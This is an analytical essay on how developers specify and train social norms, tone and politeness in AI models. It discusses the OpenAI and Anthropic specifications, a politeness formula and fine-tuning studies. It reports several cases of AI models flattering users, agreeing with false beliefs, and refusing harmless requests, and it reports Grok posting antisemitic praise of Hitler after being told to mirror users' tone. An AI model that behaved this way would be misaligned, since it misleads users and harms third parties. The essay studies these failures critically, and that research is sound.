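Ranking instructions by who gives them settles many conflicts quickly. It works less well when a user asks for a joke about someone else, because users can consent only to jokes about themselves.

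### The manners OpenAI asked for in 2025

The first Model Spec included social norms, but in an odd place. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Respect social norms and applicable law" under the objective "Reflect well on OpenAI". This wording implies that a model should be polite because rudeness would reflect badly on the company.

OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec had two chapters on manner, which *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) summarised. "Be approachable" described a warm, empathetic and helpful style and how others could adapt it. "Use appropriate style" covered formatting and delivery, such as when to use bullet points. By October, OpenAI had combined its guidance on both subjects under "Use appropriate style".

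In October 2025, OpenAI asked for "context-appropriate humor, playfulness, or gentle wit" in a model's replies. It wanted the model to sound "like a colleague, rather than a close personal friend", and to write replies that a user could show to a coworker, a teacher or a doctor. OpenAI also wanted the model to answer a goodbye with a goodbye instead of asking whether the user needs anything else, and not to mistake a thank-you for a goodbye.

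The worked examples are more informative than these descriptions. In one pair, OpenAI judges the same two replies differently depending on the user's tone. When a user writes "Hello," the right reply is "Hello! How can I assist you today?" and the wrong one is "Yo! What's up?" When the user writes "yooooooooo", the second reply is right and the first is wrong.

Other cases distinguish between much more similar replies. In one, a user is dreading Monday. OpenAI approved a reply that suggested looking forward to a good coffee or a playlist. It marked down one that proposed an "epic breakfast" and the user's favourite hype songs, because it was hyperbolic, and rejected another for not being subtle. Worked cases are a sensible way to teach this norm, since few people could have stated it in advance. But plenty of friendly people use phrases like "epic breakfast", so the verdict reflects one company's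 taste, and a reader in another country might have chosen differently.

OpenAI allowed for some differences between countries. In one example, a user in the United States asks whether all lives matter, and the model says yes but explains that people have used the phrase to reject the Black Lives Matter movement. When a user asks a similar question in Korean, the model says yes without the explanation. This is a good illustration of how the same words carry different meanings in different places. The examples don't show what the model should tell a Korean speaker in Los Angeles, who might want the explanation too.

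### Why OpenAI doesn't just ask for good behaviour

In its March 2026 explanation, OpenAI argued that even a capable model needs more than an instruction such as "be helpful and safe". Intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but it can't settle which values should take priority when people disagree. If that instruction were the whole specification, people would have no text to argue about and the model would make all the decisions.

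A public text also lets users tell a fault from a deliberate choice, and gives OpenAI's departments a common text to debate. It can make up for missing context, since a model seldom has full information about the user's situation. OpenAI compares the document to a written constitution, which needs something like case law because its drafters can't foresee every dispute.

Instructions that only make up for a model's weaknesses can go out of date. OpenAI once advised models to show their working before giving the answer to a hard calculation. Its newer models learn to do this in training, so the advice has lost its purpose. The same might be true of some advice about tone.

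OpenAI also set itself the useful test that, given a realistic request, a reader should be able to write a reply that another reader recognises as clearly inside or outside the rules, with some judgement allowed at the margins. "Never explain how to build a bomb" passes this test, but "Be warm" would probably fail without its worked examples, because two readers could have very different ideas of warmth.

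### The rewrite of October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values for its models: being faithful to what people intend, minimising harm, being honest and open, helping people decide things for themselves, and acting with care. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms, attending to the circumstances of the people affected, and doing work they can rely on, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Treating social norms as part of care gives a model a better reason to be polite than protecting the company's reputation.

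In the same update, OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance and said that style should adapt to what people prefer. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and use good judgement when those instructions don't cover a situation. The update keeps the levels of authority. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are still defaults that users and deployers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

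OpenAI also added several pages on using context, such as earlier conversations and stored memories. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes the new rule that the model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". A request made once, in one situation, doesn't become a standing preference unless the user says so. If a user has told the model that she is pregnant, it must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. A preference that the model has inferred never outranks an explicit instruction from the same level or above. Most people follow these norms of discretion without thinking, and the rules are specific enough to test, though working out the context is a separate problem.

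Social norms often protect people who aren't in the conversation, so following them is different from adapting to a user's preferences. A user may prefer savage jokes about Tom, but Tom's office may not accept them. OpenAI has instructions for both preferences and norms, and the difficult cases will be those where the two conflict. Adapting style to the user's preferences could also lead to sycophancy. OpenAI guards against part of this by making objectivity a stronger default, which a model may not drop because of what the user seems to want to hear.

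OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new text. It said the same of the October 2025 version, and in March 2026 it gave four reasons. Training may lag behind the text, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. Training can also teach something the text forbids, and it can't cover every situation. Finally, a model may give the right replies in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. What the specification says about humour, for example, is therefore weak evidence of how ChatGPT jokes, and vice versa.

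The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews AI companies' documents, thinks the new version is much like the old one, which he considered solid. His main criticism, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that many of the new examples are too easy because several considerations all point to the same answer. Such examples don't show a model or a reader what to do when considerations conflict. This is a serious fault in a document organised around values, because people seldom need help when kindness and honesty favour the same reply.

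Mowshowitz also objects to the removal of material on kindness, curiosity and loving humanity, which OpenAI counted as style guidance. "Loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire," he writes. OpenAI could answer that care now covers some of the same ideas. But he is right that the label hides a choice, because whether to be kind to someone who has lost a parent is a moral question, unlike whether to use bullet points.

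The retired style rules also let outsiders judge replies by OpenAI's own standard. They could point to the Monday cases, for example, and say that a reply was too gushing. With fewer such cases, users will find it harder to tell whether a behavior is a fault or something OpenAI intended. Helping them tell the difference was one of OpenAI's main reasons for publishing a specification.

### Anthropic's constitution

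Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude, whereas OpenAI regards people as the main readers of the Model Spec. Anthropic describes Claude with words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects a model that learned from human text to reason with human concepts.

The January text contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, mostly against helping to cause catastrophes, and otherwise favours judgement over rules. Anthropic argues, in part, that a model might learn the wrong lesson from a bad rule. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, even when this won't help the person, might come to treat protecting itself as more important than meeting people's needs. This is a conjecture about how models generalise from training, though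 the experiments with insecure code make it more plausible.

On humour, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be able to have fun and play where appropriate. It wants Claude to adapt its tone to the setting "like a good actor who makes ethical choices about what parts to play", while its values stay the same. It also asks for a very strong default towards "acting in conventional, expected ways", though that passage is more about ethical conduct than etiquette. Deployers can adjust many of Claude's defaults, and users can adjust some within the limits deployers set.

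This approach should handle unusual requests better than a list of rules. For example, no rule about condolences is likely to cover a widow who wants help with a rude limerick that her husband would have loved. But Anthropic gives far fewer sample replies than OpenAI did in 2025, so two readers could easily disagree about whether Claude's limerick met the standard. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude won't always behave as the text describes, and promises to be open about the differences it finds.

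Mowshowitz thinks the October rewrite may have widened the contrast between OpenAI's approach and Anthropic's, even though OpenAI now begins with values too. On his reading, OpenAI's five values are still principles for action, and OpenAI has removed some of the language about character that the two documents used to share.

### Why no text can be complete

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, compares instructions for an AI system with contracts between people. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible situation. Economists have long accepted that nobody writes one. People can't foresee every situation, describing the ones they do foresee takes time, and some of what they care about is hard to describe or hard for a court to check.

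Rules for manners are even harder to write because so many details matter. If the right joke depended on only ten yes-or-no facts about Tom, the user and the audience, a complete rulebook would need 1,024 entries (2¹⁰), and with twenty facts it would need more than a million. A writer can combine many entries, but only by guessing which facts won't matter.

Incomplete contracts still work because courts and communities supply terms that the parties left out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. Someone puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker whose contract also left out vases would walk around it, knowing roughly what terms courts and communities would supply. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some way of filling gaps as people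 do.

OpenAI can leave gaps in its text and tell the model to follow relevant norms, but this is slightly circular for social norms, because the model must already have a good idea of them to fill the gaps. A general value is therefore most useful for norms the model has learned well, and least useful for the private customs of a small forum, which someone will have to describe.

Adding more rules can also do harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work in economics showing that strong rewards for the measurable parts of a job can reduce effort on the rest. If a developer rewards a model for expressing sympathy and a grader counts phrases such as "I'm so sorry", the model may learn to produce those phrases and pay less attention to what a bereaved user asked. Here, a vaguer instruction could lead to better replies.

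### Three lines about tone

Gaps in a short instruction can be dangerous when nothing clearly outranks that instruction. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people in public on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

xAI apologised on 12 July and gave its own account of the cause. It said that a change to the code around the chatbot had been active for 16 hours and had left Grok open to influence from users' posts, including extremist ones. xAI then ran experiments to find the responsible lines in Grok's instructions, and named three. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply. The third told it to reply just like a human and keep things engaging.

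According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to be engaging, and to go along with earlier posts in a thread, even hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or declined.

The line about matching tone expresses an ordinary social norm, and OpenAI's "yooooooooo" example illustrates much the same one. But OpenAI put tone at the lowest of its five levels, so a user's manner can change how the model greets people without changing what it will say about Jews. xAI's account suggests that nothing in Grok's instructions reliably prevented a user's tone from affecting the substance of its replies.

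This is xAI's explanation of its own failure, and outsiders couldn't repeat its experiments on the same system. xAI also said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model, but that can be only partly true, because something in the model turned three lines about tone into praise for Hitler. Another model with the same instructions might have copied the slang without the hatred. This is a reason to test norms about tone on abusive threads as well as friendly ones.

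### A formula for politeness

Numbers might seem to offer a way round vague words. The best-known attempt comes from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, in *Politeness* (1987). They studied acts that threaten a person's "face", meaning the wish to be liked and to be left free to act. Requests and criticism are common examples, and teasing can be another. They proposed that the weight of such an act is

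W = D + P + R,

where D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how large an imposition the act is in their culture. As W rises, people speak more carefully. At low values they say the thing outright. At higher ones they add friendliness, then apologies and deference, then only hint, and at the highest they say nothing.

Suppose three people want to tease Tom about his trouble with the printer, and score each quantity from 1 to 5. The scores are invented.

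| Speaker | D | P | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's deskmate of twenty years | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Tom's manager, who hardly knows him | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| A new trainee whom Tom supervises | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

The deskmate can be blunt and the trainee should be careful, which seems right. The manager's score is more worrying because it is only a little above the deskmate's, although a manager's joke can sound like a reprimand. P counts only the hearer's power because Brown and Levinson were explaining how people choose their words, and powerful people can be careless with little risk. A model that used the formula as a guide to good behaviour would be careless when writing for them. Someone could raise R to 5 because teasing hurts more from a boss, but that person would be making the judgement and using the formula only to add it up.

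Adding the three quantities also assumes that they count equally in every culture. Asking a small favour of a boss one knows well (D = 1, P = 4, R = 1) gives a total of 6, while asking a slightly larger one of a stranger of equal rank (D = 4, P = 1, R = 2) gives 7, so the request to the stranger needs more politeness. In a culture where power counts double, the totals are 10 and 8, so the request to the boss needs more.

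Fitting different weights for each culture may not be enough, because some critics think the formula's whole structure is wrong. The linguist Yoshiko Matsumoto pointed out in 1988 that a Japanese speaker must choose a more or less polite verb form even to say that today is Saturday, which imposes on nobody. Sachiko Ide argued in 1989 that much Japanese politeness is about recognising one's place in a relationship, not softening a threat. Matsumoto also discussed a polite phrase Japanese people use when they meet, which roughly asks the other person to look after them. This would be an imposition under the formula, but the phrase honours the hearer. Yueguo Gu made a similar point in 1990 about Chinese hosts, who may press an invitation on a guest several times. A Chinese guest may see this insistence as sincere, even though an English guest might feel cornered by it.

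It's also unclear what D and P would be for a chatbot, since it has no rank and it's hard to say how distant it is from a user it has talked to every day for a year. The formula makes more sense when the model drafts a message for one person to send to another. Even then, it is better as a list of questions (how well do you know the recipient, do they report to you, how would they take this?) than as a calculation.

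### A specification for Tom's retirement

The request for jokes about Tom, which might arrive at any of four services, is a small example of how to apply all this. A short specification for it could read as follows, with earlier rules taking precedence over later ones.

1. Harm limits: Never help anyone threaten or harass Tom. Nobody can change this rule.
2. Honesty: Never tell the user anything you believe is false. Jokes may exaggerate if listeners will recognise the exaggeration. Don't invent a believable accusation, such as stealing from the petty cash.
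3. Deployer settings: Follow the settings of the service you are on, which are in the table below.
4. Local custom: Within those settings, follow the customs of Tom's workplace and country. If the user states a wish, it beats your guess about custom.

| Service | If the user adds nothing | What the user may change | What the user may not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy-writing tool | Offer plenty of jokes, some of them sharp, and ask what Tom is known for | Subject, swearing and how far the jokes go | Nothing beyond the first two rules |
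| Employer's assistant | Tease Tom about his habits at work | Length, format and office in-jokes | No jokes about age, health, looks or whether he wanted to leave |
| Bereavement service | Offer to help, and first ask gently whether any subject is painful | The subjects, once the user has answered | No jokes about a death unless the user asks for them |
| Children's tutoring service | Offer a few gentle jokes that a child could read aloud | The topic, such as something Tom always says | No drink, sex or physical decline |

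This text uses all four forms. The first rule is fixed, the second column of the table contains defaults, the petty-cash example is a short worked case, and "gently" is a value the model has to interpret.

Harm limits come first because mistakes there are the hardest to undo. Honesty comes before the deployer's settings because users usually can't see those settings and so can't allow for them. OpenAI made a different choice in October 2025, treating honesty as a user-level default. In one of its worked examples, a deployer tells a chatbot called Fred to deny knowing whether it runs on GPT-4. OpenAI considers the denial correct behaviour for the model, but warns that the deployer may be breaking its usage policies. This approach gives businesses more freedom, but a user who sincerely asks Fred whether it runs on GPT-4 gets a false answer.

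A deployer's instructions take priority over local custom because the deployer answers for the service and knows who uses it. But this can block jokes that would be welcome. Suppose Tom has opened every meeting for a year with a joke about his own age, and a colleague asks the employer's assistant for another. Custom allows the joke but the employer's rule forbids it, so Tom misses a joke he would have loved. The employer could add "unless Tom makes such jokes himself", but then anyone who wanted to mock his age could claim that he does. Neither version is right for every office. An employer who worries more about complaints than about losing welcome jokes will leave out the exception.

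### The polite white lie

Now suppose the colleague has written the speech without help, pastes it into the employer's assistant and writes, "I'm reading this out in an hour. It's funny, isn't it?" Only one line, about the printer, is funny. In many offices a friend would follow custom and say, "It's great!" The specification above puts honesty ahead of local custom, so the assistant should not tell that lie.

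The model can still be kind. It could write, "The printer line is the best thing in it. I'd end on that and cut the two jokes before it, so people are still laughing when you raise your glass." All of this is true, and the colleague has time to use it. If the message had come a minute before the speech, a list of faults would be useless, so the model might say only that the printer line is good and worth a pause beforehand. Choosing what to mention isn't lying unless it seriously misleads the colleague about something that matters.

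OpenAI has changed its wording on white lies. In October 2025, it ruled out even those that people tell to make someone feel better. In its example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, and the model must not assure him that she will. In March 2026, OpenAI said the model should follow norms of politeness while "stopping short of white lies that could amount ..." and be against the user's interest. Read literally, the later wording allows harmless white lies, though OpenAI may not have meant it to.

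Anthropic was stricter in January 2026. It wanted Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and said Claude should not tell even the white lies that many people think are fine, such as saying you love a present you dislike.

There is a reasonable case for the lie, since everyone knows that "It's great!" just before a speech is encouragement and not a review, so perhaps it deceives nobody. OpenAI already lets models answer "How are you?" in the usual way for a similar reason. But the colleague asked a direct question and may have wanted to know. A user can also read a friend's face or ask another friend, while a chatbot's praise is useful only if the chatbot has a record of praising honestly.

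Suppose half of all speeches are good, and the model praises every good one and a share q of the bad ones. A speech it praises then has a 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q), or 1/(1 + q), chance of being good. With no white lies, the chance is 100 per cent. If the model lies about one bad speech in five, the chance falls to 83 per cent. If it lies about all of them, the chance is 50 per cent, the same as before the user asked, so although each lie might be kind by itself, the praise is worthless even to people whose speeches are good.

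Another white lie shows a gap in the specification. After the party, the colleague writes, "Tom's wife made a cake and it was awful. Write her a thank-you note saying I loved it." The honesty rule covers only what the model tells the user, so it doesn't forbid the note, but the specification doesn't explicitly allow the model to write a falsehood for someone else to send either. A cautious model might refuse or lecture the user about sincerity, which most people would find absurd. The note is the user's statement, the user knows it's untrue, and Tom's wife will be pleased. A sensible amendment would let the model write small social untruths for a user to send under their own name, unless the untruth could harm the recipient's finances or health or deprive them of a fair decision. This would allow the thank-you note but not a glowing reference for a colleague who is bad at the job.

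## Training a model to follow norms, and what the training can damage

A developer who has written a specification like the one for Tom's retirement can paste it into the system prompt. This is the cheapest way to get a model to follow norms, but it doesn't always work. Most of the alternatives change the model itself, and they can damage abilities the developer didn't mean to change. The table lists the main methods roughly in order of cost, though developers often combine them.

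| Method | What the developer supplies | Norms it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | A few sentences | Explicit |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | A collection of good replies to search | Implicit, if the collection holds a similar case |
| Add-on weights for one community | That community's replies or judgements | Implicit and local |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Good replies to many kinds of request | Implicit, if most users share them |
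| Preference training | Many comparisons between replies | Implicit |
| Training on principles or a character | A short text, and a capable model to apply it | Explicit norms and general values |

### Instructions and examples in the prompt

A deployer can convey an explicit norm at once with an instruction such as "No jokes about age", and can correct the instruction in a minute. For an implicit norm, a program can search a collection of replies a community liked and add the most relevant to the prompt. If someone asks for feedback on a sonnet, the program might add three replies that the new poets had chosen for other sonnets. This helps less when nothing in the collection resembles the request.

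Instructions about tone can have unintended effects. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, tested eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on school maths fell from 91.5 to 84.6 per cent as the prompts asked for more warmth. A prompt that reserved warmth for emotional subjects kept accuracy at 90.4 per cent. But that prompt also warned against "unnecessary warmth" in factual answers, and GPT-4o-mini seems to have applied that warning too broadly. Its answers to people seeking counselling scored 3.35 for empathy, below the 3.67 it got when the prompt banned emotional language altogether.

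The effect on Llama was different. A prompt to talk like the user's closest friend raised its maths score from 39 to 65 per cent but halved its score for medical reasoning. The maths score may have risen because the long instructions helped it organise its working. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) likewise found, across 13 open models, that agreeable personas increased sycophancy much more in some models than in others, and that a persona reduced it in a few. A deployer therefore has to test an instruction about tone on the particular model, and test it again when the developer replaces that model.

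### Small add-ons and small datasets

A model's behaviour depends on large tables of numbers called weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps these fixed and trains a small addition to them. If W is a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. B and A hold 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1 per cent of the 16.8 million in W. A company could train one addition for the comedy writers and another for the new poets, each on demonstrations or comparisons, and load whichever it needed.

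Fine-tuning on demonstrations may not need much data either. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) changed the behaviour of GPT-3 with only 80 examples. Solaiman and Dennison chose eight sensitive subjects, wrote down a position on each, and hired a professional writer to answer 80 questions in line with those positions. Seventy of the questions covered broad subjects such as history and technology, and the other ten targeted subjects on which the model had done badly.

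Three people rated each new answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the intended position, without knowing which model had written it. The fine-tuned models scored higher than both the originals and control models that Solaiman and Dennison had fine-tuned on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. Larger models benefited more, and the largest model's scores on most tests of ability stayed within 1 per cent of the original's. The original models often described women in terms of motherhood or anatomy. The fine-tuned models used more words about personality but showed some new biases, such as describing women with the word "tomboy".

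PALMS taught one answer per question, from an American point of view. Its answer to "What makes a person beautiful?" is that standards differ between people, cultures and generations. That would suit an essay, but it is a cold reply to a teenager whose classmates have just called her ugly. Developers have since moved to much larger training pipelines. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company fine-tunes a model on a broad set of ideal replies written by people or other models, then trains it further with rewards from various sources.

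### Preference training with the context left out

Preference training suits implicit norms because raters only have to say which of two replies is better. The standard mathematical model of their choices gives each reply a score r, called its reward. With the context c included, the probability that a rater prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x, c) = σ(r(x, c, y₁) − r(x, c, y₂)),

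where x is the request and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

Suppose 90 per cent of raters prefer the sharper of two jokes about Tom on the comedy-writing tool, and 10 per cent prefer it on the employer's assistant. If the data record which service each joke appeared on, the learned reward for the sharper joke minus that for the milder one is ln(0.9/0.1), or about +2.2, on the comedy tool and about −2.2 on the employer's assistant. If the developer pools equal amounts of data from the two services and leaves out the service, raters prefer each joke half the time and the difference is 0.

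When the difference is 0, the raters' choices favor neither joke, so whatever else the developer rewards decides which one the model tells. The model can become bland if that other reward favors blandness. Suppose the developer subtracts 1 from the sharper joke's reward as a precaution. With context, the difference on the comedy tool is still positive, at +1.2, so the sharper joke wins there. Without context, the difference is −1 everywhere, so the comedy writers get the gentle joke too.

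Blandness can arise even without a precaution. Suppose there is a third joke, a stock line about golf. On each service, 30 per cent of raters prefer it to the joke that suits the service, and 80 per cent prefer it to the one that doesn't. Although it is neither service's favourite, it beats each of the other jokes in the pooled data with 55 per cent of the votes, so its learned reward is 0.2 higher than theirs.

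Training can turn that slight lead in reward into a large difference in how often the model gives each reply. In the standard theory, ideal training multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in reward and β controls how closely the model must keep to its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1, a common setting, a lead of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4. A model that told the three jokes equally often before training would tell the golf joke 79 per cent of the time afterwards. Real training won't match this ideal exactly, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

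Including the context in the data would prevent this, as long as the raters have it when they judge and the model has it when it replies. It would also keep the larger group's taste from prevailing everywhere, as the comedy writers' taste prevailed over the new poets'.

### Norms from fifty countries

In *SAFEWORLD* (2024), Yin, Qiu and colleagues built preference data that included one important part of the context, the place. GPT-4-turbo listed 100 norms and laws for each of the 50 most populous countries, then added regional and ethnic variations. After other programs and local people checked the list, it contained 7,447 cultural norms and 6,652 public policies. One of the project's examples is that a green hat is an offensive gift in China.

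The training data paired each good reply with two kinds of bad reply. Some cited the right norm but responded to the user in the wrong way, and others responded in the right way but got the norm wrong. A fairly small model trained on these pairs beat GPT-4o on all three of the project's automatic measures. Human judges from nine countries also favoured it, with a win rate nearly 20 per cent higher for helpfulness and harmlessness. But the training and test questions came from the same collection of norms, which probably inflated the trained model's results.

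GPT-4-turbo wrote the norms but did poorly on questions that only implied them. This is good evidence that a model can learn a norm and still fail to apply it, and a good reason to train on replies instead of lists of facts.

Some of the replies Yin and colleagues wanted were impolite. They thought a model should decline to compare cultures or impose one group's rules on another, which is debatable but understandable. But their examples of such requests include one from a visitor to Thailand who is embarrassed about foot odour and asks how to raise it politely with hosts who expect guests to remove their shoes. Most people would just help. If a model learned to refuse such requests, it would have learned to over-refuse from data meant to teach it courtesy.

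The method suits explicit norms because each entry in the collection is a sentence. But nobody could finish such a list, and the large developers now focus more on describing principles or a character from which a model can work out the specifics.

### Training a character

Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the full details of how they train models on their specifications. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) developed a method that anyone can inspect. They wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a humorous, a loving and a malicious one.

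Maiya and colleagues had a larger model read the statements and answer a set of requests in character. The small model they wanted to train answered the same requests without the statements. They then used preference training to make the small model favour the replies in character. Next, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and they fine-tuned it on those. They trained three open models this way, using LoRA adapters throughout.

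A model's description of itself is weak evidence of how it behaves, so the researchers tested the characters indirectly. They told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and to reply without naming its choice. Another model then guessed the choice from the reply. From 25,000 replies, they ranked about 150 traits by how often the model favoured them. Training moved the traits they wanted up the ranking and the opposite traits down. The trained characters also withstood attempts to break them better than characters set by a system prompt, and the models' scores on standard ability tests hardly changed.

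This is an efficient way to teach a manner, but social norms are often about when to change it. The humorous character's statements include one about finding ways "to introduce levity" even in serious discussions. If a bereavement service told such a model to be serious, it might keep joking despite that instruction too. A statement such as "I joke when the other person seems to welcome it" would be closer to a norm, but harder to train, because the requests would have to include some from people who don't welcome jokes.

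### Warmth and wrong answers

The best-known evidence that social training can do damage comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), whose experiments were first published in 2025. Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer while keeping the facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations.

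The warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four tests. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The gap was often wider when the user's message contained something personal or mistaken.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
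| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who is feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that they think it is. The original model kindly corrects them, while the warm model says how sorry it is and agrees that the Earth is flat.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but the effect was still 7.0 points after adjusting for length. They refused harmful requests about as often as before, and four of the five did as well as before on tests of general knowledge. Most importantly, the researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

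The damage occurred without training on user approval, since no user voted on any of these replies. The rewriting instructions in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) specified the manner of "someone's closest and most supportive friend" whatever the subject, so the training didn't teach a norm about when to be warm. A doctor or programmer who talked to every stranger that way would be breaking a norm.

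### Was it the warmth?

Shi and colleagues objected that the experiment had no control group trained on the original replies. They rebuilt the data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on either the original replies or warm versions of them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | Before | After original replies | After warm replies |
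|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, maths | 39 | 25 | 41 |
| Qwen, maths | 83 | 84 | 80 |
| DeepSeek, maths | 82 | 55 | 59 |
| Llama, trivia | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Qwen, trivia | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| DeepSeek, trivia | 49 | 35 | 44 |

Training on the original replies often did at least as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the mismatch between rambling chat logs and short test questions. That is convincing for these models, but it doesn't explain why training on cold replies to the same kind of conversation left Ibrahim's larger models almost unharmed. Small models may lose more from any fine-tuning. The trivia scores for Llama and Qwen also suggest that warmth itself did some damage, although chattier answers may have scored lower because the test required an exact match.

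The new study provides less evidence about sycophancy. In its test, the three models already echoed the user's opinions more than 93 per cent of the time before any fine-tuning, so training them to be warmer could not have raised the rate much.

Shi and colleagues also tried a remedy. They collected 4,803 requests closer to the tests and had GPT-4o write two sets of answers, one warm throughout and one with a tone matched to the task: direct for maths, firm with mistaken users, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support. On a test of whether a model sticks to what it believes under pressure, the models trained on matched tones did better than the uniformly warm ones, by 42 to 27 per cent for Llama, 51 to 22 for Qwen and 62 to 55 for DeepSeek. However, they did 2 to 4 points worse on medical exam questions, and in two of the three models honesty was still lower than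 before training.

Another remedy is to train the model on examples that combine warmth and disagreement. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) rewrote users' messages to be blunt and sceptical, and the assistant's replies to be warm and calming. All four models they trained became warmer and less likely to go along with harmful requests, though their general knowledge declined modestly. Ordinary warm examples may mostly show an assistant being nice to people who are easy to agree with. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise suggest learning from skilled therapists, who have to contradict people kindly.

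### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

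Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a candid reply to a bad business plan scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.3 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback counts half as much as the main reward, the candid reply wins by 1.15 to 1.05. If the developer then weights the two equally, the flattering reply wins by 1.5 to 1.3, even though the developer never decided to favour flattery.

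OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the tests required before release didn't include one for sycophancy, and the company released the update. Afterwards it promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to stop a launch. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

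The episode shows how approval can mislead a developer, because users' approval of the update helped cause the fault and then hide it. It is weaker evidence of how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, since OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data.

### Taking the user's side

Flattery can also do harm when no fact is at stake. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions, views or self-image. The 11 models they tested affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided they were, the models sided with the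 user 51 per cent of the time on average.

A forum's verdict is a sanction that records a norm fairly directly. Models that followed this community's norms would have agreed with its verdicts far more often, so their sycophancy was a failure to follow those norms rather than a result of following them too well. But this is only one community, and Cheng and colleagues recruited only participants in the United States for their experiments, so users elsewhere might judge some of the quarrels differently.

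In the most realistic experiment, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a more candid one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model felt about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Participants reported their intentions straight after the chat, so the results don't show whether fewer of them went on to apologise. Cheng and colleagues report in the study's 2025 preprint that the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain the results.

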